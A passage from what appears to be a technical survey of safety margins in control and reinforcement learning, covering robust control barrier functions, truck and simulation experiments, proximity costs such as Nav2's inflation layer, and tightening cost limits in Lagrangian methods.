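Suppose that the disturbance adds an error of size at most D to the command. It can then lower ḣ by up to |b|·D. Together with the extra term, the net effect is |b|²/ε − |b|·D, which is smallest when |b| = εD/2, where it equals −εD²/4. By the same reasoning as for the painted line, a system that starts in the safe set keeps

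h ≥ −εD²/(4γ).

The system stays in a set a little larger than the original, and this set grows with the square of the disturbance D. The condition does not include D, so a designer can build the filter first and work out the guarantee once an estimate of D is available.

*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with γ = 1 and D = 3. With ε = 1, the guarantee is h ≥ −2.25, and simulated paths left the safe set. Reducing ε to 0.1 tightens the guarantee to h ≥ −0.225, and the paths stayed inside, but the filter pushed them much deeper into the safe set and performance suffered.

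They remedy this by letting ε depend on h and grow as the system moves away from the boundary, so the robust term fades where it isn't needed. A common choice is ε(h) = ε₀·e^(λh), where λ sets how quickly the term fades and λ = 0 keeps ε constant. *A Tunable Universal Formula for Safety-Critical Control* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses a term that varies with the state, and scales it by a factor between 0 and 1. Larger factors make the controller more robust and more conservative.

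### The truck experiments

In 2022, Alan and colleagues tested these filters on a full-size truck without a trailer. The truck followed another vehicle at 16 m/s until that vehicle braked hard. The safety function h was the gap between the vehicles minus a minimum gap that depended on both speeds. To make the runs comparable, they recorded one braking event and streamed it to the truck as if it were live, while a real lead vehicle repeated the maneuver. They calculated h from the recording.

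In simulation, the ordinary cruise controller let the gap fall below the minimum, but the plain CBF filter did not. On the road, both consistently let it fall below the minimum because the truck's acceleration lagged behind its commands. Actual and commanded acceleration differed by up to about 4 m/s², so the researchers designed the robust filter for 4.5 m/s². They tried nine settings, with three runs each and a barrier gain of 0.1 per second.

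| ε₀ | λ | Guaranteed lowest h | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 m | 22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.88 m | 2.99 m | 6.19 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m | 3.54 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.01 m | 0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.64 m | −1.03 m | 2.22 m |
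| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.59 m | −0.86 m | 3.07 m |

The last column shows how much farther back than the intended 25 m the truck drove before the braking began. This extra distance was at least 4.3 m for the five settings that kept the minimum gap and at most 3.5 m for the four that failed. Among the settings that kept the gap, fading the robust term reduced the smallest extra distance only slightly, from 4.69 m to 4.34 m.

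The guarantee improved far more, from −202.5 m to −7.0 m for those two settings. A guarantee of −202.5 m is useless for vehicles 25 m apart. It is so far below zero partly because the gain is low and the constant version of the guarantee divides by γ. Even the best figure in the table, −3.80 m, doesn't rule out a collision, because the minimum gap is only 2 m when both vehicles are stationary.

The guarantees also poorly predicted which setting was safest. The setting with the strongest guarantee had the lowest measured h of all nine. The evidence for the successful settings therefore comes from the road tests, which covered only one braking event.

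### Errors in the measured state

Sensor errors behave differently from pushes. If the simplified robot's distance reading is too long by e, the filter allows a speed of γ(h + e), and the robot stops at h = −e. The gain cancels out, so a reading that is 5 cm too long takes the robot 5 cm past the line whether γ is 0.5 or 4. The term σ = γe corrects this by shrinking the set by exactly e.

For more complicated systems, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, combine two robust terms:

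ḣ ≥ −γh + c₁|b| + c₂|b|².

If the error in the command is at most c₁, the linear term covers it and the original set stays safe. For a larger error D, the quadratic term limits the violation to (D − c₁)²/(4c₂γ), whereas the linear term alone would give no bound. Input-to-state safety uses only the quadratic term, so in general it protects only the enlarged set, even when errors are small.

The controller calculates its command from the measured state, so an error in the measurement causes an error in the command. The size of the command error depends on how sharply the command changes with the state. c₁ and c₂ can therefore be too large for safety as well as for performance. Very large values make the controller so sensitive that a small measurement error produces a large command error, which reduces the measurement error the system can tolerate.

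In one simulation, a robot followed a winding path that partly lay outside a corridor, while its state estimate always made it look safer than it was. With an error of 0.1, a plain CBF and one with only the quadratic term both let the robot leave the corridor. Using both terms kept it inside for errors up to a threshold. But with c₁ = c₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and stopped following the path.

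The older *measurement-robust CBF* needs a known bound on the measurement error and protects the original set while that bound holds. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that such a function may not exist even where an ordinary CBF does. In their one-dimensional example, the state started slightly outside the safe set and grew without bound once the error was large enough, but their own controller kept it bounded. A CBF always yields a filter of their kind if commands are unlimited, but real actuators have limits.

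### Time between updates

A digital controller updates its command every T seconds and holds it constant between updates. The simplified robot covers γhT metres during one interval, which is at most h if γT ≤ 1. With ten updates per second, the gain γ can therefore be as high as 10 per second without extra margin. If a(x) and b(x) change between updates, for example because a vehicle is turning, the condition can hold at each update and still fail in between.

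*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, by Breeden, Garg and Panagou, distinguishes the *controller margin* from the *physical margin*. The controller margin is the term that the designer adds to the condition, written σ above. The physical margin is the effective shrinkage of the safe set, measured in h. For a linear condition with gain γ, the physical margin is σ/γ, so two filters with the same controller margin but different gains can keep very different distances from the boundary. The extra effort that the filter requires from the actuators depends on the controller margin, and the physical margin determines which tasks become impossible.

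One study compared formulas for the margin on a simulated vehicle that drove around an obstacle of radius 10 with ten updates per second. A formula from earlier work bounds the change between updates with an exponential, and it gave a controller margin of 1.3 × 10⁵⁰. A simpler bound on how far the state can move gave 570. The best formula uses the second derivative of h, which measures how fast ḣ changes, and gave 0.13. All three margins are valid, and they differ only because some of the bounds are looser than others.

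Faster updates also help the best formula more. Its physical margin shrinks with the square of the update interval T, from 0.013 at 0.1 s to 0.00013 at 0.01 s, while the simpler formulas' margins shrink in proportion to T.

Three of the seven versions had margins so large that the vehicle turned away from its target. In a second simulation, a spacecraft had to point an instrument at a target while keeping it away from a forbidden direction. Three versions failed here too, but because the quadratic program could not satisfy the condition, and the spacecraft drifted away from the target.

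### When the margin needs more braking than exists

The wall robot shows how this happens. With the added term σ, the filter requires

u ≥ 2 − 2γh/v + 2σ/v.

With γ = 2, σ = 0.2 and a speed of 1 m/s, the required braking at h = 0.1 m is exactly 2 m/s², the robot's maximum. At h = 0.05 m it is 2.2 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. Inside the buffer zone the condition requires h to increase, but full braking can only keep it constant. If a push or a bad sensor reading puts the robot there, the filter can't return a command, even though full braking would still stop the robot before the wall.

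A better margin accounts for weakened braking. If faults can reduce braking by up to 0.4 m/s², the designer can use h = p − v²/3.2, which assumes 1.6 m/s² of braking. Full braking always satisfies the plain condition for this function, even with the fault. The extra distance is 0.06 m at 1 m/s and 0.25 m at 2 m/s, because more is needed at higher speeds.

Kim distinguishes candidate CBFs from valid ones. A *candidate* CBF is any smooth function h whose safe set contains only states that meet the safety requirement. It is *valid* only if, at every state in that set, some command within the machine's real limits meets the condition. The proof that h stays non-negative applies only to valid CBFs, so someone who assumes validity without checking it has in effect argued only that the system is safe if a safe controller exists.

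A small change to a function can determine whether it is a valid CBF. Alan and colleagues consider an inverted pendulum whose safe angles and rotation speeds form an ellipse. Their function h is a valid CBF if it includes the product of angle and rotation speed, which tilts the ellipse. Without the product, h fails the strict form of the condition because the motor torque has no immediate effect on h when the angle is greatest and the rotation speed is zero.

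Validity depends on the machine's dynamics and command limits, which the designer can't freely choose, and on the safety function, the class-K function and the range of states. Restricting that range can make an invalid candidate valid. For the wall robot, distance alone can serve as the safety function with a gain of 2 if a separate limit keeps the speed at or below 1 m/s, because the required deceleration γv is then at most 2 m/s². The command affects distance only through speed, so the filter needs a *high-order CBF*, which applies the same kind of condition twice, first to distance and then to γp − v.

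Kim tested high-order CBFs on a simulated robot that had to pass ten obstacles in a 10 m by 10 m area. The robot's top acceleration was 5 m/s². Kim ran 100 trials for each combination of gain and speed limit. The table shows collisions per trial, with the same gain at both stages.

| Gain | Speed limit 1 m/s | Speed limits of 2 to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 30–33% |
| 4 | 17% | 60–68% |
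| 5 | 50% | 74–82% |

The quadratic program became infeasible in at most 8% of trials for any combination. With a gain of 3 and a speed limit of 2 m/s, 31% of trials had collisions and none had infeasibility, so a designer who watches only for solver failures can miss most of the danger. Kim points out that zero collisions don't prove a setting valid, and 100 trials without a collision are still compatible with a violation rate of about 3% per run.

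A cruder constraint that only kept the predicted position outside the obstacles over the next step or two led to collisions in 87–93% of trials. The same constraint led to no collisions on a robot that could change speed instantly, or on an arm modelled in the same way. These machines can always avoid a stationary obstacle by stopping, so success on one of them is weak evidence that a method will work on machines with inertia. The same is true of the simplified robot in this section. Stopping does not guarantee safety when obstacles move, because h can fall while the robot stands still.

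### Letting the gain vary

An *optimal-decay CBF* deals with infeasibility by making the gain part of the optimisation. The filter solves

minimise |u − u_nom|² + w(ω − γ)² subject to ḣ ≥ −ωh,

where ω is the gain it actually uses, γ is the preferred gain and w is the penalty for departing from it. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, describe a closely related program, which leaves the decay rate free in the same way while also steering the system to a goal within a fixed time.

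With the wall robot at h = 0.05 m and σ = 0.2, the fixed gain of 2 left no solution. Full braking makes ḣ zero, so the condition ḣ ≥ −ωh + σ holds if ω is at least 4. But the physical margin is σ/ω, so raising ω from 2 to 4 reduces it from 0.1 m to 0.05 m, the robot's current value of h. Reducing the margin to find a solution is sensible for a robot that can still stop, but designers should record when the filter does this because the margin they specified is no longer in force.

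The method assumes that h is above zero, because at h = 0 the gain multiplies zero and changing it has no effect. It also can't repair an invalid candidate. For example, suppose a robot is 0.2 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and its safety function is distance alone. The condition −v ≥ −ωp holds for any ω of 5 or more, so the program has a solution, but the robot needs 0.25 m to stop and will hit the wall. The optimal-decay filter only ensures that a command exists now, so a valid CBF is still needed to ensure that one will exist later. A later section covers other methods, which change the gain according to a rule or to data collected during operation.

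### Dynamic safety margins

*Dynamic safety margins* are one way to construct a valid CBF. The designer starts with a controller that can bring the system to rest at a chosen reference point and keep it there. The margin measures how close the system would come to its limits if that controller were switched on now with the reference point fixed. The wall robot's h, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, is a simple case.

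At each step, the filter sets both the command and the speed at which the reference point moves. It can always use the stabilising controller's command and keep the reference point still. For a suitable class-K function, this choice satisfies the condition throughout the safe set, so the program always has a solution there. Freire and Nicotra's original version assumes no outside disturbance.

*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) gives two constructions for a later version that allows for disturbances. One uses a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like number that is zero when the system rests at the reference point. The margin is Γ − V, where Γ is the threshold for V below which the system is guaranteed to stay within every limit. Disturbances can raise V only while it is below a level χ, because above that level the stabilising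 controller outweighs them. The filter therefore also requires Γ ≥ χ, so that if V reaches Γ, disturbances can't raise it further. In practice, this keeps the reference point far enough from every limit to leave room for the disturbance.

The other construction predicts the system's path under the stabilising controller and surrounds it with a tube, much as tube model predictive control does. Both constructions assume a known bound on the disturbance, an accurate model apart from that disturbance, and a connected path of rest points at which the controller can hold the system. A vehicle that can't stop, such as an aeroplane in flight, would need some other set of steady states in place of the rest points.

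In one simulation, a controller tried to drive a body to a position of 1 m when the limit was 0.8 m, while a disturbance of up to 2 m/s² acted on it. The non-robust filter let the body approach the target fastest, but the body slightly exceeded the limits. The filter's optimization program also became infeasible, so it needed a slack variable, which lets the program violate the barrier condition in exchange for a penalty. Both robust filters kept the body within all the limits and never needed the slack. In a second simulation, with an inverted pendulum, the non-robust filter performed well until disturbances caused a spike in the slack and the pendulum exceeded its limits. Both robust filters kept the pendulum within its limits.

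The robust filters reduced performance somewhat. With the Lyapunov function the body moved more slowly, and with the tube it moved faster at first but settled further from the limit. The Lyapunov formulas keep the reference point about 0.28 m from the 0.8 m limit. Under the same stabilising controller, a steady disturbance of 2 m/s² shifts the body by only 0.2 m. That margin would also be enough for a varying disturbance, because the controller doesn't overshoot. The other 0.08 m comes from using an ellipse to describe the states the body can reach under the disturbance. Freire and colleagues note that input-to-state safety can be less conservative but tends to allow small violations, which may be unacceptable in safety-critical uses.

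## Penalising closeness to danger

A safety filter needs a model of how each action will change h. An agent that learns by trial and error often has no such model, so its designer may put the margin in the cost signal instead. A *proximity cost* starts penalising the agent before it reaches the true limit.

### Why charging only for violations is not enough

Suppose the wall robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the wall and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in contact with it. The cost is zero at both 1 m and 1 cm, but the reward is higher at 1 cm, so the robot has no reason to keep the larger distance. The best policy stops just short of contact, where a small error towards the wall causes a violation.

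Agents do get some warning, because most algorithms learn to estimate the future cost from each state. If the robot has often hit the wall from 10 cm away, that state gets a high estimate. But the agent learns this from collisions. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that stopped violating the limit would no longer be penalised and would lose its knowledge of the danger. In the paper's tests, standard algorithms with a cost limit of zero still violated it at a low, steady rate after training had converged.

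Learning from recorded data makes this worse. Operators usually stop a robot just before a collision, so the recordings end in states that are still safe but would have led to a crash. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that existing methods often treat all these states as safe.

Costs that apply only once a constraint is violated are still common. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has a fixed cost for hitting a solid obstacle, breaking a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb or leaving the permitted region. Its costs for hazard regions and excess height can grow with the size of the violation, but they too are zero until the agent crosses the threshold.

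### Common proximity costs

The table lists four common forms of the penalty for the wall robot. Here p is the distance to the wall, m = 0.20 m is the width of the buffer zone and s = 10 per metre is a decay rate. The robot approaches at 1 m/s and takes ten steps per second.

| Proximity cost | Formula | At 0.30 m | At 0.15 m | At 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened hazard | 1 if p < m, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
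| Linear ramp | max(0, 1 − p/m) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exponential decay | e^(−sp) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Approach charge | max(0, p_(t−1) − p_t) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Widening a hazard moves the line where the robot settles, so a small error takes it into the buffer zone instead of into the wall. Inside the buffer zone, however, the penalty is the same at 15 cm from the wall as at 5 cm. A linear ramp fixes this by increasing the penalty as the robot gets closer.

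A cost that decays exponentially with distance from danger never reaches zero, so no policy can meet a cost limit of zero. Designers therefore usually set the cost to zero beyond some distance.

The total approach penalty depends only on how much closer the robot gets to the wall. Moving from 1 m to 0.2 m adds a penalty of 0.8 at any speed. A robot that then stays where it is receives no further penalty, and neither does one that drives along the wall 1 cm away.

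None of these costs takes proper account of speed. At 0.20 m the linear ramp is still zero, but a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.25 m to stop. One remedy is to apply the ramp to the safety function h instead of the distance. Another is a *safety index*, which Ma and colleagues define as

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ is its rate of change, d_min is the required distance, and σ, n and k are positive tuning parameters. The sign is the opposite of h's, so a positive φ means danger.

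With d_min = 0.2 m, n = 1, k = 0.25 s and a negligible σ, the wall robot's φ at 0.4 m from the wall is −0.2 if the robot is standing still and +0.05 if it is approaching at 1 m/s. These parameters only work up to about 1.5 m/s. Above that speed, some states with a negative φ are too close to the wall for the robot to stop.

The algorithm requires φ to fall at every step while φ is positive, and to stay at or below zero after that. It learns from experience how each action changes φ, so it needs no model of the robot's motion. On four simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym, it had a few violations early in training and none after convergence. It earned less reward than standard algorithms, partly because some of those drove straight through the hazards. In a simulated road intersection, the few remaining collisions came from other cars driving into the vehicle after it had stopped.

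### The inflation cost in ROS Nav2

Route planners use proximity costs too. Nav2, the navigation package of the Robot Operating System (ROS), divides the floor into small cells and gives each one a cost. The documentation for EasyNav, another navigation package, describes the scale that both use: 0 is free space, 1 to 252 are increasingly undesirable, 253 is right next to an obstacle, 254 is an obstacle and 255 is unknown.

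Nav2 assigns 253 to every cell within the robot's inscribed radius r of an obstacle, where r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline. If the robot's centre were in such a cell, the robot would touch the obstacle. Farther out, Nav2's *inflation_layer.hpp* (2026) calculates

cost = 252·e^(−s(d − r)),

rounded down, where d is the distance to the obstacle and s is the *cost scaling factor*. The cost drops to zero beyond a chosen *inflation radius*. The defaults in Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* are an inflation radius of 0.55 m and a scaling factor of 10.

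The next table applies the formula to a round robot with a radius of 0.20 m. The last two columns use the settings from before and after one user tuned a robot, as reported in the forum post *TurtleBot4 Navigation Tuning Result*.

| Distance from robot's centre to obstacle | Default (0.55 m, factor 10) | Before tuning (0.35 m, factor 4) | After tuning (1.25 m, factor 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 253 | 253 | 253 |
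| 0.25 m | 152 | 206 | 236 |
| 0.30 m | 92 | 168 | 222 |
| 0.40 m | 34 | 0 | 196 |
| 0.50 m | 12 | 0 | 173 |
| 1.00 m | 0 | 0 | 92 |

Despite its name, a higher scaling factor lowers the cost at any given distance, because it makes the cost fall faster. Before tuning, the cost dropped from 138 to 0 at 0.35 m, so going farther out did not reduce it any more. With the new settings, the robot planned paths farther from walls and obstacles.

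The planner then weighs these costs against distance. Macenski, Booker and Wallace (2024), in *Open-Source, Cost-Aware Kinematically Feasible Planning for Mobile and Surface Robotics*, give the cost of a move as

distance × (1 + w × cell cost / maximum cost),

where w is a weight. The default in Nav2's *Smac 2D Planner* is 2.

Suppose that the robot can take a 10 m aisle that is 0.5 m wide. Its centre is then 0.25 m from both walls, so each cell costs 152 with the default inflation settings. With w = 2 and a maximum cost of 252, the aisle costs as much as

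10 × (1 + 2 × 152/252) = 22.1 m

of open floor. The planner takes the aisle only if every open route is longer than 22.1 m. With w = 8 the figure is 58.3 m, and with w = 0 the planner ignores the walls until the robot would touch them.

Macenski and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated warehouse with paths of about 85 m. The path ran close to the walls at a weight of 0 and kept to more open space at weights of 1 to 4. Weights of 5 or more penalised narrow spaces severely, and at 8 the planner chose a different route altogether.

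Widening the field can make the planner less likely to avoid narrow aisles. With the tuned settings in the table, the aisle costs 28.7 m, but a 10 m path that stays 1 m from the walls now costs 17.3 m. The planner therefore accepts a detour with that clearance only if it is no longer than 16.6 m, compared with 22.1 m before. The planner chooses between routes by their difference in cost, so raising the cost everywhere can have little effect.

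Nav2's *Tuning Guide* recommends a smooth field across the whole width of halls and aisles instead of a thin band around the walls. This steers the planner towards the middle long before it nears an obstacle. The guide advises increasing both the "cost scale" and the radius, which is confusing because a smooth, wide field needs a *low* scaling factor.

### AutoCost

The shape of the cost matters even more in reinforcement learning. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried to eliminate violations in Safety Gym with two common algorithms. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) solves a constrained problem at each policy update. *PPO-Lagrangian* multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts it from the reward, increasing λ while the cost is above the limit.

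With a cost limit of 0.5, the average cost per episode fell to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither algorithm eliminated violations, because costs fluctuated around the limit and could not go below zero. The researchers then tried stricter limits and different costs.

| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit of −0.1 | Almost no violations, large loss of reward | No improvement |
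| Cost limit of −1.0 | No violations, large loss of reward | No improvement |
| Charge for approaching | No violations, large loss of reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| The same charge, with a refund for retreating | Violations remained | Violations remained |
| Charge of 1 for every step that brings the robot closer | No violations, very low reward | Almost no violations, very low reward |
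| Hand-set cost with a threefold margin | No violations | No violations |
| Cost found by automated search | No violations, more reward than the threefold margin | No violations, more reward than the threefold margin |

No policy can meet a negative limit, because the cost is never below zero. CPO therefore reduces cost at every update without regard to reward. PPO-Lagrangian maximises R − λ(J − d), where R is the reward, J is the cost and d is the limit. Since d does not depend on the policy, changing the limit affects behaviour only through λ. A later section covers stricter limits that a policy can meet.

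Assigning a negative cost for moving away from a hazard failed because it makes a limit of zero meaningless. A robot can cross the hazard and then cancel the cost by driving away. The cost of 1 per step also applies when the distance stays the same, so a robot accumulates cost while standing still. A slow approach also accumulates more cost than a fast one because it takes more steps.

The automated search started with 50 random cost functions, each a small neural network with 41 parameters that received only the hazard sensor readings. The researchers trained both algorithms with each function, kept the 10% of functions with the fewest violations, made random changes to them and repeated the process. Once more than 10% of the functions had no violations, the researchers kept the ones among these with the highest reward. The search took 54 hours, compared with about 4 hours for ordinary training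 on the same task.

The resulting function penalises the robot for being next to a hazard, much as a hand-made proximity cost would. Violations fell to zero, but the combined cost, which also includes the original cost for violations, stayed above its limit of zero, so the algorithm kept working to reduce it. A negative limit has a similar effect, but here the penalty comes mainly from states near hazards, which may be why the robot kept more of its reward. The original cost was still necessary, because some violations remained when the cost found by search was used alone.

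The function also worked on tasks outside the search. The robot had no violations after convergence when it had to push a box, when solid pillars replaced the hazards, or when a car-like robot replaced the simpler one, though reward was lower than without the added cost. On Doggo, a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations with the searched cost. CPO did not, but it also failed to learn the task, earning almost no reward with or without that cost.

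The comparison with the threefold margin somewhat favours the search, because He and colleagues picked the searched function for its high reward from many trained candidates but tried only a few hand-set margins. A hand-set margin tuned as carefully might come closer to the searched function's performance. But it would still need the size of each hazard and the robot's distance from it, whereas the searched function uses only sensor readings. The searched function is also specific to Safety Gym's sensors, and other algorithms might need a more conservative function.

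### Later work on learned costs

An agent with a proximity cost still has to get close to danger to learn from it. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) avoids this by training the agent with a safety filter. When the filter replaces an action, the agent receives an "imaginary cost", which is the safety index that the original action would have produced minus the index after the replacement. The agent can learn that an action was dangerous without carrying it out, but the method requires a working filter and a way to predict the result of the rejected action.

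Another approach adds cost where the agent underestimates danger. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) bases this extra cost on a memory of earlier experience. Replacing it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 gave worse results, which suggests that placing the cost well matters more than making it large.

Language models can now write the cost function. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) combined costs from a language model with hand-made ones and improved them over several rounds. On one Safety Gym task, an ordinary agent reached the goal in every episode but entered hazards 0.22 times per episode. The best version of their method also reached the goal every time, and it never entered a hazard. When a different formula from the language model scored the candidate cost functions, the agent reached the goal in only 87% of episodes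 and still entered hazards 0.013 times per episode. The hazards were always in the same places, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in new layouts.

Xue and colleagues asked a language model to propose a cost function stricter than the written safety rule, so that it would also mark states near a violation as unsafe. Each proposal had to flag every one of up to 100 known unsafe examples, and the share of safe examples it flagged had to fall within a chosen range. The second check is a simple way to measure, before training starts, how much a proximity cost restricts the agent.

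They then extended three existing algorithms with this cost and a learned model that simulates what would happen next. The training data contained no violations. The table shows averages over 17 tasks.

| Algorithm | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after | Tasks within the limit before | Tasks within the limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 | 8 |
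| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 15 |

Safety improved a lot, but reward fell by at least half. The table divides costs by 10 and counts anything up to 1 as safe, so an agent could average ten unsafe steps per episode and still pass. Safety was much worse without the learned model, and also when the language model didn't have to be stricter than the rule, so the gains depend on both.

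### Rewards based on the CBF condition

A designer can also charge the agent for breaking the CBF condition during training. The penalty is

max(0, −ḣ − γh),

which is the amount by which h falls too fast. For the simplified robot with γ = 2 per second, an approach at 1 m/s costs nothing at 0.5 m and 0.6 at 0.2 m. At 0.2 m/s the robot can come within 0.1 m for free. This makes the penalty better suited to docking than a distance-based cost, which also charges a slow and careful approach.

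Kim tested such a penalty in the crowd-navigation study described earlier. The robot moved among 10 to 20 moving obstacles and could change its velocity instantly. Kim compared two trained policies, one with the penalty and one without, over 500 test episodes each per crowd size. With 20 obstacles, the penalty alone reduced the collision rate by 3.8 percentage points.

If the episodes were independent, that difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A second round of training might also give a different result. The evidence for the filter is much stronger. It lowered the collision rate of the policy trained without the penalty by 8.6 points. Using the filter on the policy trained with the penalty lowered the rate by just one more point. All four combinations did worse as the crowd grew.

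Like any penalty, this one gives no guarantee, because the trained policy can still choose an action that breaks the condition.

### When a shortcut outweighs the penalty

Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per metre travelled. It moves at 1 m/s. A safe route is 16 m long, so it scores 4 points. A shortcut is only 6 m long, but the robot spends 4 s of it in the buffer zone, where a linear ramp charges 0.5 per second on average. If w is the weight of the proximity cost, the shortcut scores

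20 − 6 − 4 × 0.5 × w = 14 − 2w.

The shortcut is better whenever w is below 5. With w = 6 it scores 2 points and the robot takes the safe route.

Suppose the same robot also has to reach a charger in the buffer zone. The trip is 10 m long and includes 5 s in the buffer zone at the same average penalty, so it scores 10 − 2.5w. With w = 6 the score is −5, so the robot does better by staying where it is. It goes to the charger only if w is below 4 but avoids the shortcut only if w is above 5, so no single weight works for both tasks. The designer could lower the proximity penalty around the charger, make it depend on speed, or close the shortcut with a hard constraint.

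*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots with a learned simulator, avoids a fixed weight. If the algorithm subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, trajectories with a high reward can still score well even when they exceed the cost limit. The method instead keeps reward and cost separate and raises the weight while the average cost is too high. This removes the need to guess the weight, but it controls only the average cost and does not correct a proximity cost that is wrong for the charger.

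### Signs of a bad proximity cost

An agent that stands still violates no constraints, so a useless policy can have a low violation rate. One result from Xue and colleagues may be an example. On a task with a simulated running robot, CAPS went from a reward of 0.98 and a cost of 9.17 to exactly 0.00 for both. On this scale, a reward of zero is as low as the worst run in the training data. With figures like these, it helps to watch what the robot does. If it barely moves, the weight is probably too high or the buffer zone covers every route to the goal.

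A robot that circles is harder to spot because it keeps moving. It may circle the edge of the buffer zone because the penalty on every route in exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. If only moving closer to a hazard is penalised, the robot can also circle right next to one without penalty. Plotting the robot's distance to the goal over time reveals the first case, and plotting its distance to the nearest hazard reveals the second.

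The most dangerous fault is a cost function that gives a short violation a lower total cost than a long stay in the buffer zone. Suppose the ramp averages 0.5 per second in the buffer zone and the cost inside the hazard is 1 per second. Driving around the hazard takes 5 s in the buffer zone, for a total cost of 2.5. Driving straight across takes 1 s in the buffer zone and 0.5 s in the hazard, for a total of only 1.0. An agent that minimises this cost will drive through the hazard, even though it would have avoided it if only violations had counted.

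In this example, the penalty inside the hazard has to exceed 4 per second to give the longer route the lower total penalty. A safer design gives violations a separate penalty and limit, so that time outside the buffer zone can't offset them. In either case, designers should record violations separately from the proximity penalty, because the combined total can fall while violations rise.

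## Tightening the cost limit in reinforcement learning

A designer can also put the margin in the limit on total cost, without changing the cost signal. If the expected cost of an episode must not exceed d, the designer trains the agent with a limit of d − ε. The margin ε covers errors in the cost estimates and imprecise training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) tightens the limit this way when the policy must strictly meet it, and loosens it slightly when small violations are acceptable.

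### How the Lagrangian method applies the margin

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the Lagrangian method as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. PPO-Lagrangian, described earlier, is one version of it. With a margin, the score to maximise is

R − λ(C − (d − ε)),

where R is the expected reward of an episode, C is its expected cost and λ is the multiplier. The agent changes its policy to raise the score, and the algorithm then updates the multiplier:

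λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − (d − ε))),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the tightened limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the cost limit d is 25 and the current policy incurs a cost of 22 per episode. Without a margin, the multiplier falls, which encourages the agent to incur more cost. With a margin of ε = 5, the multiplier rises, because 22 is above the tightened limit of 20.

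This earlier response helps because the multiplier reacts late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a penalty can lag behind changes in the policy if it starts only after the average cost passes the limit. The margin then has to cover how far the cost can rise before the penalty catches up.

An *augmented Lagrangian* starts penalizing the cost before it reaches the limit, without a separate margin. *CSPO* (2026) shows that its squared penalty, with weight ρ, begins when the cost is λ/ρ below the limit, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. With λ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the penalty begins 4 units below the limit. But training still settles at the original limit, so the final policy has no margin unless the designer also tightens the limit.

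### The price of the margin

Zuo and colleagues bound the lost reward by mixing two policies. The best policy within the real limit has reward R* and cost at most d. A strictly safe policy has reward R₀ and cost d − Ξ, where Ξ is its *slack*. Before each episode, a weighted coin toss picks the safe policy with probability ε/Ξ and the best policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most

(1 − ε/Ξ)·d + (ε/Ξ)·(d − Ξ) = d − ε,

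so the mixture meets the tightened limit. Its expected reward is

R* − (ε/Ξ)·(R* − R₀).

The best policy under the tightened limit earns at least this much reward, so the margin reduces reward by at most ε/Ξ times the reward gap between the two policies.

For example, suppose the cost limit is 10 per episode, and the best policy earns 100 points at a cost of 10. A safe policy earns 60 points at a cost of 5, so its slack is 5. For a margin of 0.5, a mixture of the two runs the safe policy in 10% of episodes, which lowers the average cost to 9.5 and the average reward to 96. The margin therefore reduces the reward by at most 4 points, or 10% of the 40-point gap between the policies. If the margin is larger than the slack of every available policy, no policy can meet the tightened limit.

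The multiplier λ gives another estimate of the reward lost to the margin. Once training has converged, λ is the rate at which reward falls as the designer tightens the limit. This rate never decreases as the limit gets stricter, so a margin of ε reduces reward by at least ε times the λ from training at d, and at most ε times the λ from training at d − ε. If λ settles at 3 for a limit of 10 and at 5 for a limit of 9.5, the margin of 0.5 reduces reward by 1.5 to 2.5 points. These figures assume that training finds the best policy at each limit, so they are only rough with neural networks.

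### Violations that cancel out

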